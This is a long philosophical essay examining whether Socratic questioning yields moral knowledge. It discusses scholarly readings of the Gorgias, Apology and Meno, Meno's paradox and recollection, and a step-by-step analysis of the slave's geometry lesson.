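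Vlastos proposed in 1985 that Socrates uses "know" in two senses. In the strict sense, knowing something means being certain of it and unable to be wrong. In the weaker sense, it means holding a belief that has survived questioning. Socrates can then deny having any moral knowledge in the strict sense while claiming plenty of it in the weaker one. This explains the passage in the *Gorgias* well, since the arguments of iron and adamant would provide the weaker kind of knowledge and the denial would concern the strict kind.

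Lesher thinks the second sense is unnecessary. Car repairs are unreliable, but someone who says that his car has been repaired still means that it works, while admitting that he may be mistaken. He isn't using a special sense of "repaired" that allows for the car still being broken. Socrates could likewise have said that he thinks he knows. Lesher adds that Socrates usually insists that one word stands for one quality, so he is unlikely to use "know" ambiguously without saying so. Socrates also doesn't sound tentative when he claims knowledge. He tells the jury that he will never fear death, which for all he knows may be good, more than things he knows to be bad.

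The point about tone is weaker than the other two, because a person can act firmly on a belief that he would reconsider if he heard a better argument. Socrates does this when he refuses to escape from prison. But Lesher is right that admitting one could be wrong doesn't require a new meaning for "know".

Lesher's own solution is that Socrates claims to know that particular acts are right or wrong, but denies knowing the basic truths about virtue, such as what it is, how people acquire it, and whether it makes them happy. This fits most of the denials, but it fits the *Apology* less well, because "doing wrong is bad and shameful" is a general statement, even if Socrates has one act of disobedience in mind. That statement is weaker than the one he denies knowing in the *Gorgias*, since someone can know that doing wrong is bad without knowing that it is worse than suffering wrong. This difference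 in strength removes the contradiction between the two passages, but it isn't Lesher's distinction between particular acts and general truths.

Brickhouse and Smith distinguish between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* it is so. On their view, Socrates has some knowledge of the first kind but lacks wisdom, which requires the second. Wolfsdorf objects that Socrates' Greek doesn't consistently mark this distinction. He also examines thirty-two passages that scholars have cited as claims to ethical knowledge and accepts only five, including the one about doing wrong. He thinks Plato wrote these five for dramatic reasons, not for readers to fit into a theory. That may be true of a passing remark, but it is harder to believe of a sentence on which Socrates stakes his life. Brickhouse and Smith's distinction makes good sense even if Socrates had no fixed words for it. If they are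 right, Socrates himself cannot fully explain why some of his firmest moral beliefs are true.

None of these proposals shows that questioning produced the knowledge Socrates claims. Lesher thinks Socrates found most everyday goods and evils obvious, and that neither he nor the people he talked to doubted that one should tell the truth or honour one's parents. If so, he knew these things before he questioned anyone and could use them to check theories of virtue.

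### How much repeated testing adds

Brickhouse and Smith think the questioning helps justify Socrates' beliefs. According to *Socratic Philosophizing*, they hold that no single refutation proves much, but that Socrates has been through a great many and his moral beliefs have survived them all. People who defended the opposite beliefs have always ended up yielding to his. He also draws support from religious sources: the oracle at Delphi, which said that no one was wiser than he was, and a divine sign that stops him when he is about to make a mistake. His remark in the *Gorgias* that everyone who disagrees becomes ridiculous sounds like an appeal to his record in these refutations.

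A belief's record of surviving Socrates' questions is evidence for it only if a false belief would probably have failed at some point. Suppose that a true belief survives every conversation, that a false one has an 80% chance of surviving each, and that the results are independent. Someone who began 50% confident in a belief could then be about 90% confident after it survived ten conversations. But if a false belief agrees with everything that people in Athens take for granted, it will survive however many of them Socrates talks to, so more conversations add no evidence.

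Socrates' conversations were not a very good test of his beliefs, because he chose most of the questions and his opponents seldom got to look for weak points in his position. Some of his victories also don't support his beliefs. Polus, for example, yielded because he accepted a doubtful definition. But some of Socrates' beliefs, such as his view that we shouldn't return wrongs, went against what many Greeks thought, so they probably didn't survive questioning just because everyone shared them. Repeated questioning could therefore give Socrates better-supported beliefs, though probably not conclusive arguments "of iron and adamant."

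Only Socrates has the support of all his arguments, because he was present at every conversation. Someone who talks to him once hears one argument and has to take his word that the others went the same way.

### The Socratic fallacy

In 1966, the philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of making moral knowledge impossible to find. As Wolfsdorf sets out the charge, Geach attributed two principles to him:

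- A person who doesn't know what a virtue is cannot know whether anything is an example of it.
- It is no use trying to find out what the virtue is by giving examples.

Someone who believes that we must be able to define a term to know what it applies to, and that examples cannot lead us to the definition, cannot start from either examples or a definition. Geach thought the first principle, now known as the Socratic fallacy, was plainly false, since "we know heaps of things" without being able to define the terms we use. A man who cracked his neighbour's ladder can surely know that hiding the damage would be dishonest, even if he could not define honesty well.

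Socrates does say things that sound like the first principle. In the *Hippias Major*, he imagines going home to a critic who asks how he can know whether a speech, or anything else, is fine when he doesn't know what the fine is. Euthyphro is prosecuting his father over the death of a hired labourer, and Socrates tells him that he would never have dared to do this without clear knowledge of what is pious. In the *Republic*, Socrates goes further and says that until he knows what justice is, he can hardly know whether it is a virtue or whether it makes people happy.

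One response is that Socrates is making a more modest claim. Gerasimos Santas, Vlastos and John Beversluis note that Euthyphro's case is unusual and controversial, so settling it may take an expert, and a definition may be what makes someone an expert. Ordinary cases wouldn't need a definition. Lesher suggests that the critic's "How will you know?" may be a real question. Someone who can't say how he knows something looks foolish but may still know it. Brickhouse and Smith think the critic is challenging Socrates' authority to judge such matters in general, so Socrates could still know a few cases.

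Wolfsdorf finds these readings too mild for the *Hippias Major*. The critic asks whether Socrates thinks he is better off alive than dead in such a condition, which is not a request for information. The critic is also plainly Socrates himself. If Socrates thought he knew the ordinary cases, he could have said so. This seems right about that dialogue, but the other passages are less sweeping, and the *Euthyphro* is compatible with the modest reading.

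Benson accepts that Socrates holds the principle but argues that it does no harm, because Socrates can expose inconsistent beliefs about courage without knowing what courage is or who has it. This defends Socrates' testing of other people's beliefs, but Benson admits that it is hard to see how Socrates could hope to acquire knowledge himself by this method, since he no longer expects to meet anyone who has it.

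William Prior gave the best answer in 1998. Developing an idea of Myles Burnyeat and Terence Irwin, he argued that Socrates can start from *beliefs*. Somebody who wants to know what courage is can collect apparent examples, such as a soldier who holds his position and a patient who bears an illness well, and look for what they share. He doesn't have to know that any of them is genuine, as long as he is reasonably confident that some are. When he finds a good account, he can use it to discard the examples that don't fit. People classify plants and diseases in much the same way.

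Wolfsdorf notes that Socrates rarely proceeds like this. In testing those twenty-five definitions, Socrates lists several examples and asks what they have in common only once, when discussing courage with Laches. But however rarely Socrates used it, the method shows that the search could begin without knowledge, which Geach denied.

Prior's solution is a problem for anyone who hopes that Socrates' questions led to moral knowledge. If knowledge about a virtue requires a definition, then beliefs about it become knowledge only when the search for a definition succeeds, and in the early dialogues it never does. If one rejects the requirement, as the ladder suggests one should, then many of the people in the dialogues do have moral knowledge, but they had most of it before Socrates questioned them.

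### What happened to the people he questioned

Of the thirty-four interlocutors Benson lists, twenty-one have some claim to wisdom that Socrates examines. None of them turns out to be wise, and only seven accept that they are ignorant: Charmides, Crito, Meno, Meno's slave, the reciter Ion, a young man called Hippocrates, and perhaps Nicias. Euthyphro, Laches and the boy Menexenus admit only that they can't put what they know into words, and Euthyphro later leaves, saying he is in a hurry. Others change their answers, let someone else take over, or leave.

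These are characters in Plato's works, so the numbers aren't evidence of how often the method worked on real Athenians. But Plato admired Socrates and could have shown him succeeding. He chose to portray a man who seldom persuaded people even that they were ignorant. According to Benson, Meno and the slave are the only people with whom Socrates continues the conversation after they admit their ignorance.

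Meno complains that Socrates has numbed him like a stinging fish, and Socrates replies that he is as puzzled as the people he puzzles. A little later he defends puzzlement by pointing to the slave, who has just discovered that he can't answer a question in geometry. Meno agrees that numbing the slave hasn't harmed him. Socrates argues that the slave will now want to find the answer, which he would not have tried to do while he thought he knew it and would happily have given speeches on the subject.

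The defence works for the slave, whose puzzlement made him ready to learn. He had no reputation to protect, and Socrates knew the answer and kept questioning him until he reached it. Meno's case is less encouraging. His puzzlement first leads him to argue that inquiry is impossible. After the demonstration, when Socrates invites him to resume the search for what virtue is, he asks to return to his original question of whether it can be taught.

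Puzzlement can also do harm. In Book VII of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates describe a young man who grew up respecting certain things as just and fine. Someone keeps asking him what the fine is and refuting his answers, until he decides that what he called fine is no more fine than shameful. He loses his old convictions, finds no true ones, and begins to live for pleasure. Socrates adds that the young treat refutation as a game, and recommends keeping them away from it. On this account, a person can lose confidence he had some right to. He may have believed correctly that he should honour his parents, and giving this up because he can't define honour leaves him worse off.

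Brickhouse and Smith emphasize that Socrates wants people to feel ashamed, because shame is a strong motive for living better. Shame can also make them angry. In the *Apology*, Socrates blames his prosecution on the resentment of men whom he and his young imitators had exposed.

Late in the *Gorgias*, an unashamed Callicles tells Socrates that Socrates somehow seems to be right, but that, like most people, he is not altogether persuaded. Socrates replies that Callicles, an ambitious politician, has a love of the people in his soul that resists the argument, and that he will be persuaded if they go over the same questions often and in a better way. They do not do so before the dialogue ends.

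Socrates may be right that ambition keeps Callicles from accepting a good argument. People sometimes see what the reasons support and still don't believe it, particularly when believing it would oblige them to give up a career. But Callicles also thinks he saw Socrates defeat Polus with a trick, and it is sensible to distrust an argument from someone who you think has just misled your friend, even if you can't find the mistake. We can't tell from his answer which of these is holding him back, but it does show that he isn't saying yes to please Socrates, as Charmides might be.

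The *Clitophon*, a very short dialogue passed down with Plato's works that may not be by Plato, is mostly a complaint by a disappointed admirer of Socrates. Clitophon says that Socrates is magnificent when he urges people to care about virtue. Convinced, he asked Socrates' companions what comes next, and what justice produces in the way that medicine produces health and building produces houses. They gave answers that would fit any skill, such as "the beneficial" and "the useful". One of them suggested friendship in cities, but couldn't defend it. Socrates himself said that justice helps friends and harms enemies, but then turned out to think that the just man harms nobody. Clitophon concludes that Socrates either doesn't know what justice is or won't share it, and that he is almost a hindrance to people who already care about virtue, though invaluable to those who don't yet.

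Socrates makes no reply, since the work ends there. He could have said that he never promised to teach anyone, or that Clitophon wanted to be given the answer, which would have left him with one more opinion he couldn't defend. But Clitophon had already admitted his ignorance and begun to look for the answer himself, as Socrates asks people to do, and he still couldn't tell whether the next answer he heard about justice was right.

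## How can anyone recognize a truth they do not yet know?

People can recognize a truth they do not yet know if they have something to check it against, such as a description of what they are looking for or other beliefs that the truth would explain. Clitophon seemed to have neither, since he kept hearing answers about justice and couldn't tell whether any was right. In the *Meno*, Meno suggests that anyone who tries to find out what virtue is has the same problem. Socrates replies that the soul already contains the answer and can recollect it.

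### Meno's three questions

By this point in the dialogue, Meno has failed three times to define virtue. Socrates says he is just as puzzled and suggests that they look for the answer together. Meno responds with three questions:

1. How will Socrates look for virtue when he doesn't know at all what it is?
2. Which of the things he doesn't know will he put forward as the one he is looking for?
3. Even if he comes across it, "how will you know that this is the thing you didn't know?"

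The wording of the last question comes from Ebrey's *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014). He finds an early version of the question in the poet Xenophanes, who had remarked about a century earlier that a man might happen to say what is true and still not know it.

How hard the question is depends on what a person is looking for. If you lose your keys, you don't know where they are, but you know what they look like, so you will recognize them when you find them. Ebrey contrasts this with looking for "my nephew's favourite thing to play with". Unless you had a further description, you could pick it up and put it down without realizing you had found it. Meno thinks looking for virtue is like looking for the toy.

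Socrates calls this a contentious argument and restates it as a dilemma. Gentzler, following the scholar Gail Fine, sets it out in roughly this form:

1. A person either knows a thing or doesn't know it.
2. If he knows it, he can't search for it, because he has no need to.
3. If he doesn't know it, he can't search for it, because he doesn't know what to search for.
4. So nobody can search for anything.

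The conclusion follows only if "know" means the same thing throughout. A person who knows everything about a thing has no need to search, and one who knows nothing about it has no idea what to search for, but people are usually somewhere in between. Someone who knows his sister's birthday is in May, but not which day, has something to find out and knows what it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dilemma as a false choice between complete knowledge and pure ignorance.

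This answers Socrates' version but not Meno's last question. Socrates doesn't explicitly mention recognition, and Fine and Dominic Scott think he leaves the question out. Ebrey disagrees, because he thinks someone who "doesn't even know what he will be searching for" can neither propose an answer nor recognize one, so Socrates' phrase covers both problems. Dimas, in *True Belief in the Meno*, supports this reading with a later passage, where Socrates says he has been opposing the view that we can't *discover* what we don't know and therefore shouldn't search for it.

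Dimas also notices that Socrates goes on to join Meno's slave in searching for the answer to a geometry problem that Socrates has already solved. Socrates therefore can't believe that people are literally unable to search for what they know. Dimas concludes that the dilemma is about whether a search is rational. Someone who knows the answer can't reasonably hope to discover it, and Meno complains that someone who doesn't know it can't either, because he couldn't tell when he had found it.

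On this reading, Socrates may not have dropped the question about recognition, but his numbered argument makes it easy to overlook. Even if someone refuted the argument by showing that a search can begin, Meno could still ask how it would end.

### What Laches would need

Suppose Nicias was right to define courage as knowledge of what one should and shouldn't fear. His fellow general Laches hears the definition and wonders whether to accept it. What would he need in order to recognize that it is true?

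According to Fine, true beliefs are enough for inquiry. She and Terence Irwin take Meno to assume that someone without knowledge has a blank mind on the subject, and so can't pick out what he is asking about. But Laches' mind isn't blank. He presumably believes, correctly, that a soldier who stays at his post to protect others is brave, and that a drunk who wanders into an ambush is not. With these beliefs, he can identify what the conversation is about and reject any definition that makes the drunk brave. Fine therefore holds that a person can search for what he doesn't know. She cites the slave, who knows no geometry but makes progress in it because he has some true beliefs and can revise the others.

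Fine is right that a search can begin without knowledge, but she may still ask for too much by requiring true beliefs at the start. Dimas imagines overhearing people talk about "Meno" and feeling certain that they mean a dog. You could start from that mistake and still find out who Meno is, as long as you could acquire true beliefs along the way.

It is harder to see how true beliefs would let Laches finish his inquiry. Suppose he is also considering a rival definition, that courage is sensible endurance, and both definitions fit every case he can think of. At most one states what makes brave people brave, and he can't tell which from his beliefs about the soldier and the drunk.

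Ebrey thinks that this is the difficulty Meno has found. He notes that Socrates says at the start of the dialogue that he doesn't know "at all" what virtue is. A translator's note from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the Greek phrase as very strong, but Socrates has plenty of thoughts about virtue. Ebrey takes him to mean that he can't define it. A definition has to pick out a single thing and explain why every case of virtue counts as virtue. Socrates also insists that nobody can know what a thing is like, or what its parts are, before knowing what it is. Ebrey adds that nobody could know particular cases either, because knowing that a soldier is brave, in Socrates' demanding sense, requires knowing what makes him brave. So Laches can't test Nicias's definition against anything he knows about courage, because he could have such knowledge only if he already knew the definition.

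Laches would still have his true beliefs, but Ebrey doubts that these could do the job. His example concerns virtue in general, and it works for courage too:

- Laches believes that a certain captain is brave. This doesn't tell him that courage is knowledge.
- He believes that the captain is brave and also has knowledge of what to fear. The two might have nothing to do with each other.
- He believes that the captain is brave *because* he has this knowledge. This does point to Nicias's definition, but now Laches has a true belief together with its explanation, and that seems to be what the *Meno* calls knowledge.

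If Ebrey is right, any belief that would let Laches recognize the definition would already be knowledge. But this overlooks a case. Laches might believe that knowledge makes the captain brave only because Nicias once told him so. His belief would be true and would include the right explanation, but it wouldn't count as knowledge in the *Meno* because he hadn't worked the explanation out himself. Still, this belief wouldn't help him much. If he accepts Nicias's definition because it matches something else Nicias told him, he is trusting Nicias both times rather than recognizing that the definition is true.

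Nicholas White offers a different solution. According to Gentzler, White thinks Plato concedes that people can't search for what they don't know, but holds that they can search for what they know unconsciously. On this view, Laches has known all along what courage is, and he is searching for it by trying to bring it to mind. Ebrey develops a similar idea, comparing recollection to seeing a picture of someone you had forgotten and suddenly remembering them. You wouldn't need an argument to tell you who the person is, and Laches wouldn't need one to accept the definition, because recognizing it would be part of recollecting it.

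But people also misremember faces, and feel just as sure when they do. Meno's slave answered confidently when he was wrong. According to Ebrey, Dimas thinks recollection has a recognizable feel, a sort of "aha!" moment, but Ebrey replies that Socrates never mentions one when he explains how we can tell the slave is recollecting. Without such a sign, Laches could be recollecting the truth about courage and be unable to show anyone, including himself, that he isn't just taken with a plausible phrase.

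Scott finds a deeper problem in Meno's last question, one he thinks Meno doesn't see. What a person finds depends on the description he starts from. Suppose Laches starts by describing courage as something people can show only when their lives are in danger. He may arrive at a definition that fits this description but leaves out a woman who risks her livelihood by telling her employer the truth. He can rely on his definition only if he already knew that his starting description was correct, so he needs some knowledge before he can gain any, and Scott thinks recollection supplies it.

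Ebrey objects that Meno's question isn't about a starting description. He also finds the principle that all knowledge requires earlier knowledge almost as hard to accept as the puzzle itself. And he argues that recollection wouldn't solve Scott's problem, because someone who has not yet recollected can't tell whether unconscious knowledge is guiding her, and so has no more reason to trust her conclusion. This seems right, but Scott's problem is real even if Meno didn't raise it. Polus, for example, went wrong by accepting a definition near the start and never going back to it.

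Ebrey's reading fits the *Meno* best, but on that reading the challenge depends largely on Socrates' rule that nobody knows anything about courage until he can define it. The case of the cracked ladder gave us reason to reject that rule. Without it, Laches can know that certain soldiers are brave and use them to test definitions. If two definitions pass, he can look for a new case where they give different results, as scientists do with rival theories. He could ask about a soldier who knows he has no good reason to be afraid but runs away anyway. Nicias's definition seems to make this man brave, while the definition in terms of endurance does not. Nicias could answer that no such man exists, because anyone who really knew would have stayed. Laches would then have to decide whether people can act against what they know, which is a different question but also a hard one.

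### What the soul recovers

Socrates describes recollection twice. In the first telling, before the geometry, he reports the teaching of the priests and priestesses that the soul learned everything in earlier lives. After the slave has reached the right answer, he gives an argument. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, from Project Gutenberg, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The slave gave only his own opinions, and the last of them were true.
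2. So these true opinions were in him although he lacked knowledge.
3. He either acquired what he has at some time or always had it.
4. If he acquired it, he didn't do so in this life, since nobody has taught him geometry.
5. So it was in him when he was not a human being.
6. At any time he either is or isn't a human being, so his soul has always had it.
7. So the soul is immortal.

The argument has at least two gaps. The slave might have acquired his opinions that afternoon by thinking about the questions, without anyone having taught him geometry. And although at any time he either is or isn't a human being, the times when he isn't one include times when he doesn't exist and so has no opinions.

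The second telling also changes the doctrine. Socrates now says that the soul is always "in a state of having learned". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if a mind was always in that state, there was no time when it learned. The article treats this as the beginning of a theory of innate ideas, which the mind has for as long as it exists, whether for one lifetime or many. Gentzler notes that Socrates leaves open whether the soul acquired its beliefs at some time or always had them. Near the end of the dialogue, he and Meno agree that people have neither knowledge nor true belief by nature, which is hard to reconcile with either telling.

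Plato argues for recollection again in the *Phaedo*, but this argument doesn't depend on anyone answering questions correctly. Socrates starts from the fact that two sticks can look equal to one person and unequal to another, whereas equality itself never looks unequal. We judge that the sticks fall short of perfect equality, and to do this, he says, we must already know what perfect equality is. Since we have been using our senses from birth, he concludes that we must have gained this knowledge before we were born. In a sentence that Gentzler quotes, Socrates adds that the argument applies just as much to the fine, the good, the just and the holy.

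The moral version has some appeal, because people often judge that a court's sentence is not completely just, though they may never have seen a completely just one. But perhaps they form the idea of complete justice by noticing particular faults, such as a judge who took a bribe, and imagining a case without them. They can form the idea of perfectly equal sticks in the same way, by imagining the difference between them shrinking to nothing. The *Phaedo* argument is also about an ability everyone has, so it does less than the *Meno* to explain how a person could go from a wrong answer to a right one.

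If the soul recovers knowledge from an earlier life, how did it first learn anything? Socrates says that all learning is recollection, so the soul was also recollecting when it learned what virtue is in an earlier life, and in the life before that, with no beginning. He can stop the regress by saying that the soul once learned in some other way, and he does say that it has *seen* all things. Meno's questions wouldn't rule this out, because they are about searching, and a person can learn what something looks like by coming across it by chance. But if a soul could once find out what courage is by seeing it, Socrates needs to explain why living people can't do the same.

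There is no regress if the knowledge or belief is innate, because the soul never had to learn it. But it is hard to explain why an innate belief should be true. A soul could just as easily have always held false beliefs, and holding a belief for a long time is no evidence for it.

In a 1965 article, "Anamnesis in the Meno" (*anamnesis* is Greek for "recollection"), Gregory Vlastos proposed a reading that avoids both problems. He thought the slave reaches his answer by inference, and that what Plato calls recollection is drawing logical connections between one's beliefs. The slave then needs only the beliefs he started with and the ability to reason from them. Laches, likewise, would recollect what courage is by seeing that Nicias's definition follows from, or best explains, what he himself already believes.

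Dimas argues that inference doesn't describe what the slave does. The solution depends on the slave agreeing that a diagonal cuts a square in half. Vlastos says the slave could infer this from the square's equal sides and angles, but Dimas replies that Socrates never mentions angles and that the slave may not know they are equal. Dimas adds that if Plato had meant inference, he would have called it that.

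The last point isn't convincing, because Plato could be offering a theory of what happens when people infer things. But Dimas has found a real limit to Vlastos's reading. The slave seems to accept the claim about the diagonal because it looks obvious to him in the drawing, and reasoning has to start from claims that people accept in a similar way. In ethics, people often disagree about those starting claims. Polus could use logic to work out what followed from his premises, but not to decide whether everything shameful must be painful or harmful.

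### Why coherent beliefs might be true

A person who reasons well from false beliefs will mostly end up with more false beliefs. In his later work, Vlastos framed the problem of the elenchus as how Socrates could expect to reach the truth by a method that tests only whether beliefs are consistent. Gentzler prefers this version of the problem to Vlastos's earlier one about proof, because the method could bring people closer to the truth over many conversations without proving anything in a single one. She denies that the method tests only consistency, since Socrates also wants beliefs that cover and explain a wide range of cases, but beliefs can meet that standard too and still be false. She argues that Plato saw this problem and introduced recollection to solve it.

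Gentzler has to explain more than where the right answer comes from. Suppose I have an unconscious true belief about what virtue is, but I constantly mistake efficient people for virtuous ones. When questioning brings the true account of virtue to mind, I reject it because it conflicts with my opinions about dozens of people I admire. To avoid this, she says, I must already be fairly good at telling which people are virtuous before I recollect what virtue is.

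A fixed stock of true beliefs about particular people wouldn't be enough either. For any finite number of cases, there are infinitely many false accounts that fit all of them. So Gentzler supposes that people have a standing tendency to judge new cases correctly when somebody asks about them. Her proposal then works like this:

1. Everyone has unconscious true beliefs about what virtues such as courage are.
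2. These beliefs shape how people classify what they see, so their judgements about particular cases tend to be true.
3. If someone accepts a false account of courage, enough questions about varied cases will bring out a judgement that conflicts with it.
4. He gives up the false account, perhaps after several tries.
5. When the true account comes to mind, it fits most of his judgements, so he keeps it and gives up the ones that don't fit.

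Gentzler compares this to the linguistic theory, associated with Noam Chomsky, that children have an innate grasp of a universal grammar. Children can tell that a sentence sounds wrong long before they can state the rule it breaks, and many adults never learn to state it. Similarly, Laches could tell that the drunk isn't brave without being able to define courage. People still make mistakes, especially if they have met only a narrow range of cases or if their teachers had an interest in misleading them. Socrates' remedy is to ask about a wider range of cases.

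Gentzler's view answers one of the objections to Vlastos's earlier solution. Potter worried that someone might respond to a contradiction by rejecting the one true belief that could have exposed his mistake. Gentzler's reply is that he can reject that belief and still have the tendency that produced it. If he is asked about a different case, he will probably form another true belief that conflicts with his mistake. The recollected account doesn't have to be self-evident either. He accepts it because it fits better with everything else he is inclined to think.

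How well questioning works depends on how often the person being questioned judges correctly. Suppose that Laches judges correctly in 70% of cases whether someone acted bravely, and that his mistakes are independent of one another. If Socrates asks him about twenty-one cases, there is about a 97% chance that the true account of courage will agree with most of his answers. If he judges correctly in only 30% of cases, the chance is about 3%. Questioning can therefore turn a modest tendency into a strong one, whether that tendency is towards truth or error.

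The assumption that mistakes are unrelated is also doubtful. Gentzler recognizes that the method will fail if a person's beliefs are "systematically distorted", meaning mostly false but mutually supporting. Meno can call on a slave for the geometry lesson because he owns several, and neither he nor Socrates asks whether he should own them. If Socrates had asked him about one slave-owner after another, Meno might well have said each time that the man was doing nothing wrong. His answers would have agreed with one another and with his opinion that slaves have a virtue of their own. More varied questions might have helped, such as how Meno would feel if pirates sold him, but he could have answered that this would be unjust because he was a free man.

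Gentzler replies that the doctrine of recollection, if it is true, rules out distortion on this scale, because true beliefs shape everyone's judgements. This reply depends on the evidence for the doctrine, and Socrates demonstrates it only in geometry. Gentzler thinks Plato would defend the step to ethics by pointing out that in both subjects, objective facts seem to limit what we can conclude, and we seem to discover these facts without using our senses. If unconscious true beliefs explain how people make progress in geometry, perhaps they explain progress in ethics too. She suggests that Plato chose geometry because people disagree about it less, so everyone can see that the slave has made progress.

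But the reason for choosing geometry is also a reason to hesitate before extending the result to ethics. Agreement among careful thinkers is part of our evidence that they have a reliable way of getting geometry right. If they disagree more about ethics, we have weaker evidence that they have a reliable way of getting that right. Many philosophers also deny that there are objective moral facts, though Gentzler mentions that even some of them admit that morality *seems* objective. Unconscious knowledge of moral truths would explain why it seems that way, but a strict upbringing would also explain it.

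Gentzler's proposal has a clear advantage over Vlastos's claim (A), that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation. Vlastos's Socrates had to support (A) from his experience of winning arguments, which he couldn't do without first knowing which beliefs were true. Recollection would give him a separate reason to expect true beliefs to prevail under questioning. But it doesn't give the person answering his questions any way to check that this is happening. Laches' beliefs will tend to improve if the doctrine of recollection is true, whether or not he has heard of it, but they may become just as coherent if it is false, and he won't be able to tell from the conversation which is the case.

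Gentzler's proposal also goes beyond the *Meno*, where Socrates never claims that unconscious beliefs affect how people judge particular cases. Gentzler offers this as a suggestion and supports it with a passage in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates says that only a soul that has seen the truth can take human form, because human beings have to gather many perceptions under one general idea. The proposal is speculative as a reading of the *Meno*, but Socrates seems to need some assumption of this kind for recollection to work. If an unconscious truth had no effect on anyone's conscious judgements, it would be very difficult to find by asking about those judgements.

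### Why a true belief is not yet knowledge

Socrates says the slave doesn't know the answer even when he gets it right. His true opinions have only just been stirred up, as in a dream. He will know the subject as well as anyone if someone questions him many times and in many ways.

Translators differ about whether Socrates means the same questions or different questions about the same things. Gentzler prefers the second reading, because repeating an answer wouldn't give the slave a better reason for it, while answering other questions might. Dimas suggests that the next question would be why a diagonal cuts a square in half. The slave believes that it does but presumably couldn't say why. He would have to think of possible explanations and test them, which he could do because he already has a true belief to explain. Ebrey thinks that Socrates stops where he does because nobody could go from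 knowing no geometry to having real knowledge of it in one sitting.

When Socrates later compares true beliefs to statues that run away, he says that tying them down is recollection, "as we previously agreed". Irwin and Alexander Nehamas conclude that, strictly speaking, only turning true belief into knowledge counts as recollection. Dimas points out that Socrates told Meno to watch the slave recollecting long before knowledge was in question, and that they had agreed only that the slave would end up with knowledge if the questioning continued. Dimas seems to be right, since otherwise Socrates would have promised Meno a demonstration of recollection and shown him something else. But Nehamas has a helpful idea about how true belief becomes knowledge. He thinks the slave wouldn't need any new kind of mental operation, but would just need to recollect more and more true beliefs about the subject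 until together they amounted to an explanation.

Suppose Laches has accepted Nicias's definition of courage as knowledge of what one should and shouldn't fear. Suppose also that the definition is true, but Laches hasn't thought about it much. Someone asks him whether a lion is brave. He has always said so, and a lion doesn't have that knowledge, so he drops the definition and loses a true belief. If he had worked out why courage requires knowledge, he might have said that the lion is fearless, that fearlessness is a matter of temperament, and that we admire brave people for something they understand about their situation. The question would then have strengthened his belief, since he would have found that it explained one more thing.

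Knowledge is more than true belief that stays put, although Socrates' image makes it sound that way. A stubborn Laches could hold on to the definition by refusing to discuss lions. His true belief would stay put, but he still wouldn't know what courage is, because he couldn't say why the definition was true. Someone who has worked out the reason also has a stable belief, but he keeps it because he can see what supports it, and he would give it up if the support turned out to be bad.

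This creates a puzzle about the slave's belief before he has worked out the reason for it. Dimas asks how someone could say "I believe this, and it is true" while denying that he knows it. If he has no grounds for calling it true, he shouldn't say so, and if he has good grounds, it isn't obvious what he lacks. Meno himself asks what the difference is. Dimas answers that recollection gives the slave enough reason to assert his belief, but not enough for knowledge. If so, the slave can rationally accept that a diagonal cuts a square in half before he can explain why, though he hasn't yet recognized this truth in the sense of seeing for himself why it holds.

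Working out the reason also raises Meno's last question again. People often tie down false beliefs with bad reasons and feel that they have understood something. Laches needs to recognize that his explanation of courage is correct, and he may be no better prepared for that than he was to recognize the definition. In geometry, the slave can check an explanation one small step at a time, and he can count squares to check the answer. Socrates doesn't say what Laches could use to check an explanation of courage, apart from his other beliefs about it.

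## Did the slave in the Meno see the answer, or was he led to it?

Socrates led the slave to the answer, but the slave may also have seen that it was right. The idea that solves the problem came from Socrates, though the slave could check most of the steps by counting. Plato leaves open how well the slave understood the solution, because Socrates never gives him a second square to try. When researchers in Buenos Aires gave modern students the same lesson and then asked them to double another square, almost half couldn't.

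### The lesson

McGill University's *Plato's Meno* contains the whole exchange. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long, and the slave works out that its area is four square feet. Socrates then asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area, eight square feet, would be. The slave says they would double to four feet. Socrates draws that square, which contains four copies of the original, so its area is sixteen. The right length must be between two and four feet, so the slave tries three, but that gives an area of nine. When Socrates asks again, the slave says he doesn't know.

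Socrates then makes a new drawing, in which he fits four of the original squares together into a large one. He draws a diagonal across each of the four so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts one of the original squares in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves and the original square contains two, so the tilted square has twice the area, 8 instead of 4. Its side is the diagonal of the original square.

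| Stage | What Socrates contributes | What the slave contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Original square | Draws it and explains how to find its area | Works out that the area is 4 and that twice this is 8 |
| First guess | Draws the square with sides of 4 and points out the four copies of the original inside it | Proposes 4, then says that the new square is four times as big |
| Second guess | Suggests that the side is between 2 and 4 | Proposes 3, then works out that this gives 9 |
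| Impasse | Invites him to point to the line instead of calculating it | Says that he doesn't know |
| Solution | Draws the diagonals and suggests that each one halves a square | Counts the halves, works out that the area is 8 and points to the diagonal |

The slave could have gone on guessing numbers forever. No whole number works, because 2² = 4 and 3² = 9. The exact length is √8, which equals 2√2, and no fraction equals that either. If one did, half of it would be a fraction equal to √2, and this is impossible:

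1. Suppose that √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. Write a as 2c.
3. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even too.
4. So 2 divides both a and b, which contradicts step 1.

A side of 2.8 feet gives an area of 7.84, and 2.83 gives 8.0089. The slave could get as close to 8 as he liked without reaching it, because no number of the kind he was using gives the exact length of the side in feet. When he runs out of guesses, Socrates tells him to show the line if he would rather not work it out. This is a large hint, because the line is easy to draw, though it also sounds like kindness to someone tired of arithmetic.

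### How much of the answer was his

The slave replies to Socrates 52 times in the McGill text. In 37 replies he accepts whatever the question suggests, and in two he says he doesn't know or doesn't understand. He supplies something of his own in the other 13. Ten of those are counts or easy sums, two are wrong guesses about the side, and in one he points to a line Socrates has just drawn.

The slave never rejects a suggestion. He says "no" twice, but both times he is agreeing with a negative question, such as whether four times is not double. He also agrees to things that are false, as when Socrates asks whether four lines of the length he first guessed will enclose eight square feet. That was his own opinion, so he isn't just being polite, but his "yes" is still weak evidence that something is true or that he has looked.

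The slave's answers are better evidence of his own understanding when Socrates's questions don't supply them. When Socrates asks how much three times three is, the slave has to find the answer and could get it wrong. But at the step on which the solution depends, Socrates asks, "does not this line, reaching from corner to corner, bisect each of these spaces?" This question contains the answer, so the slave needs only to agree.

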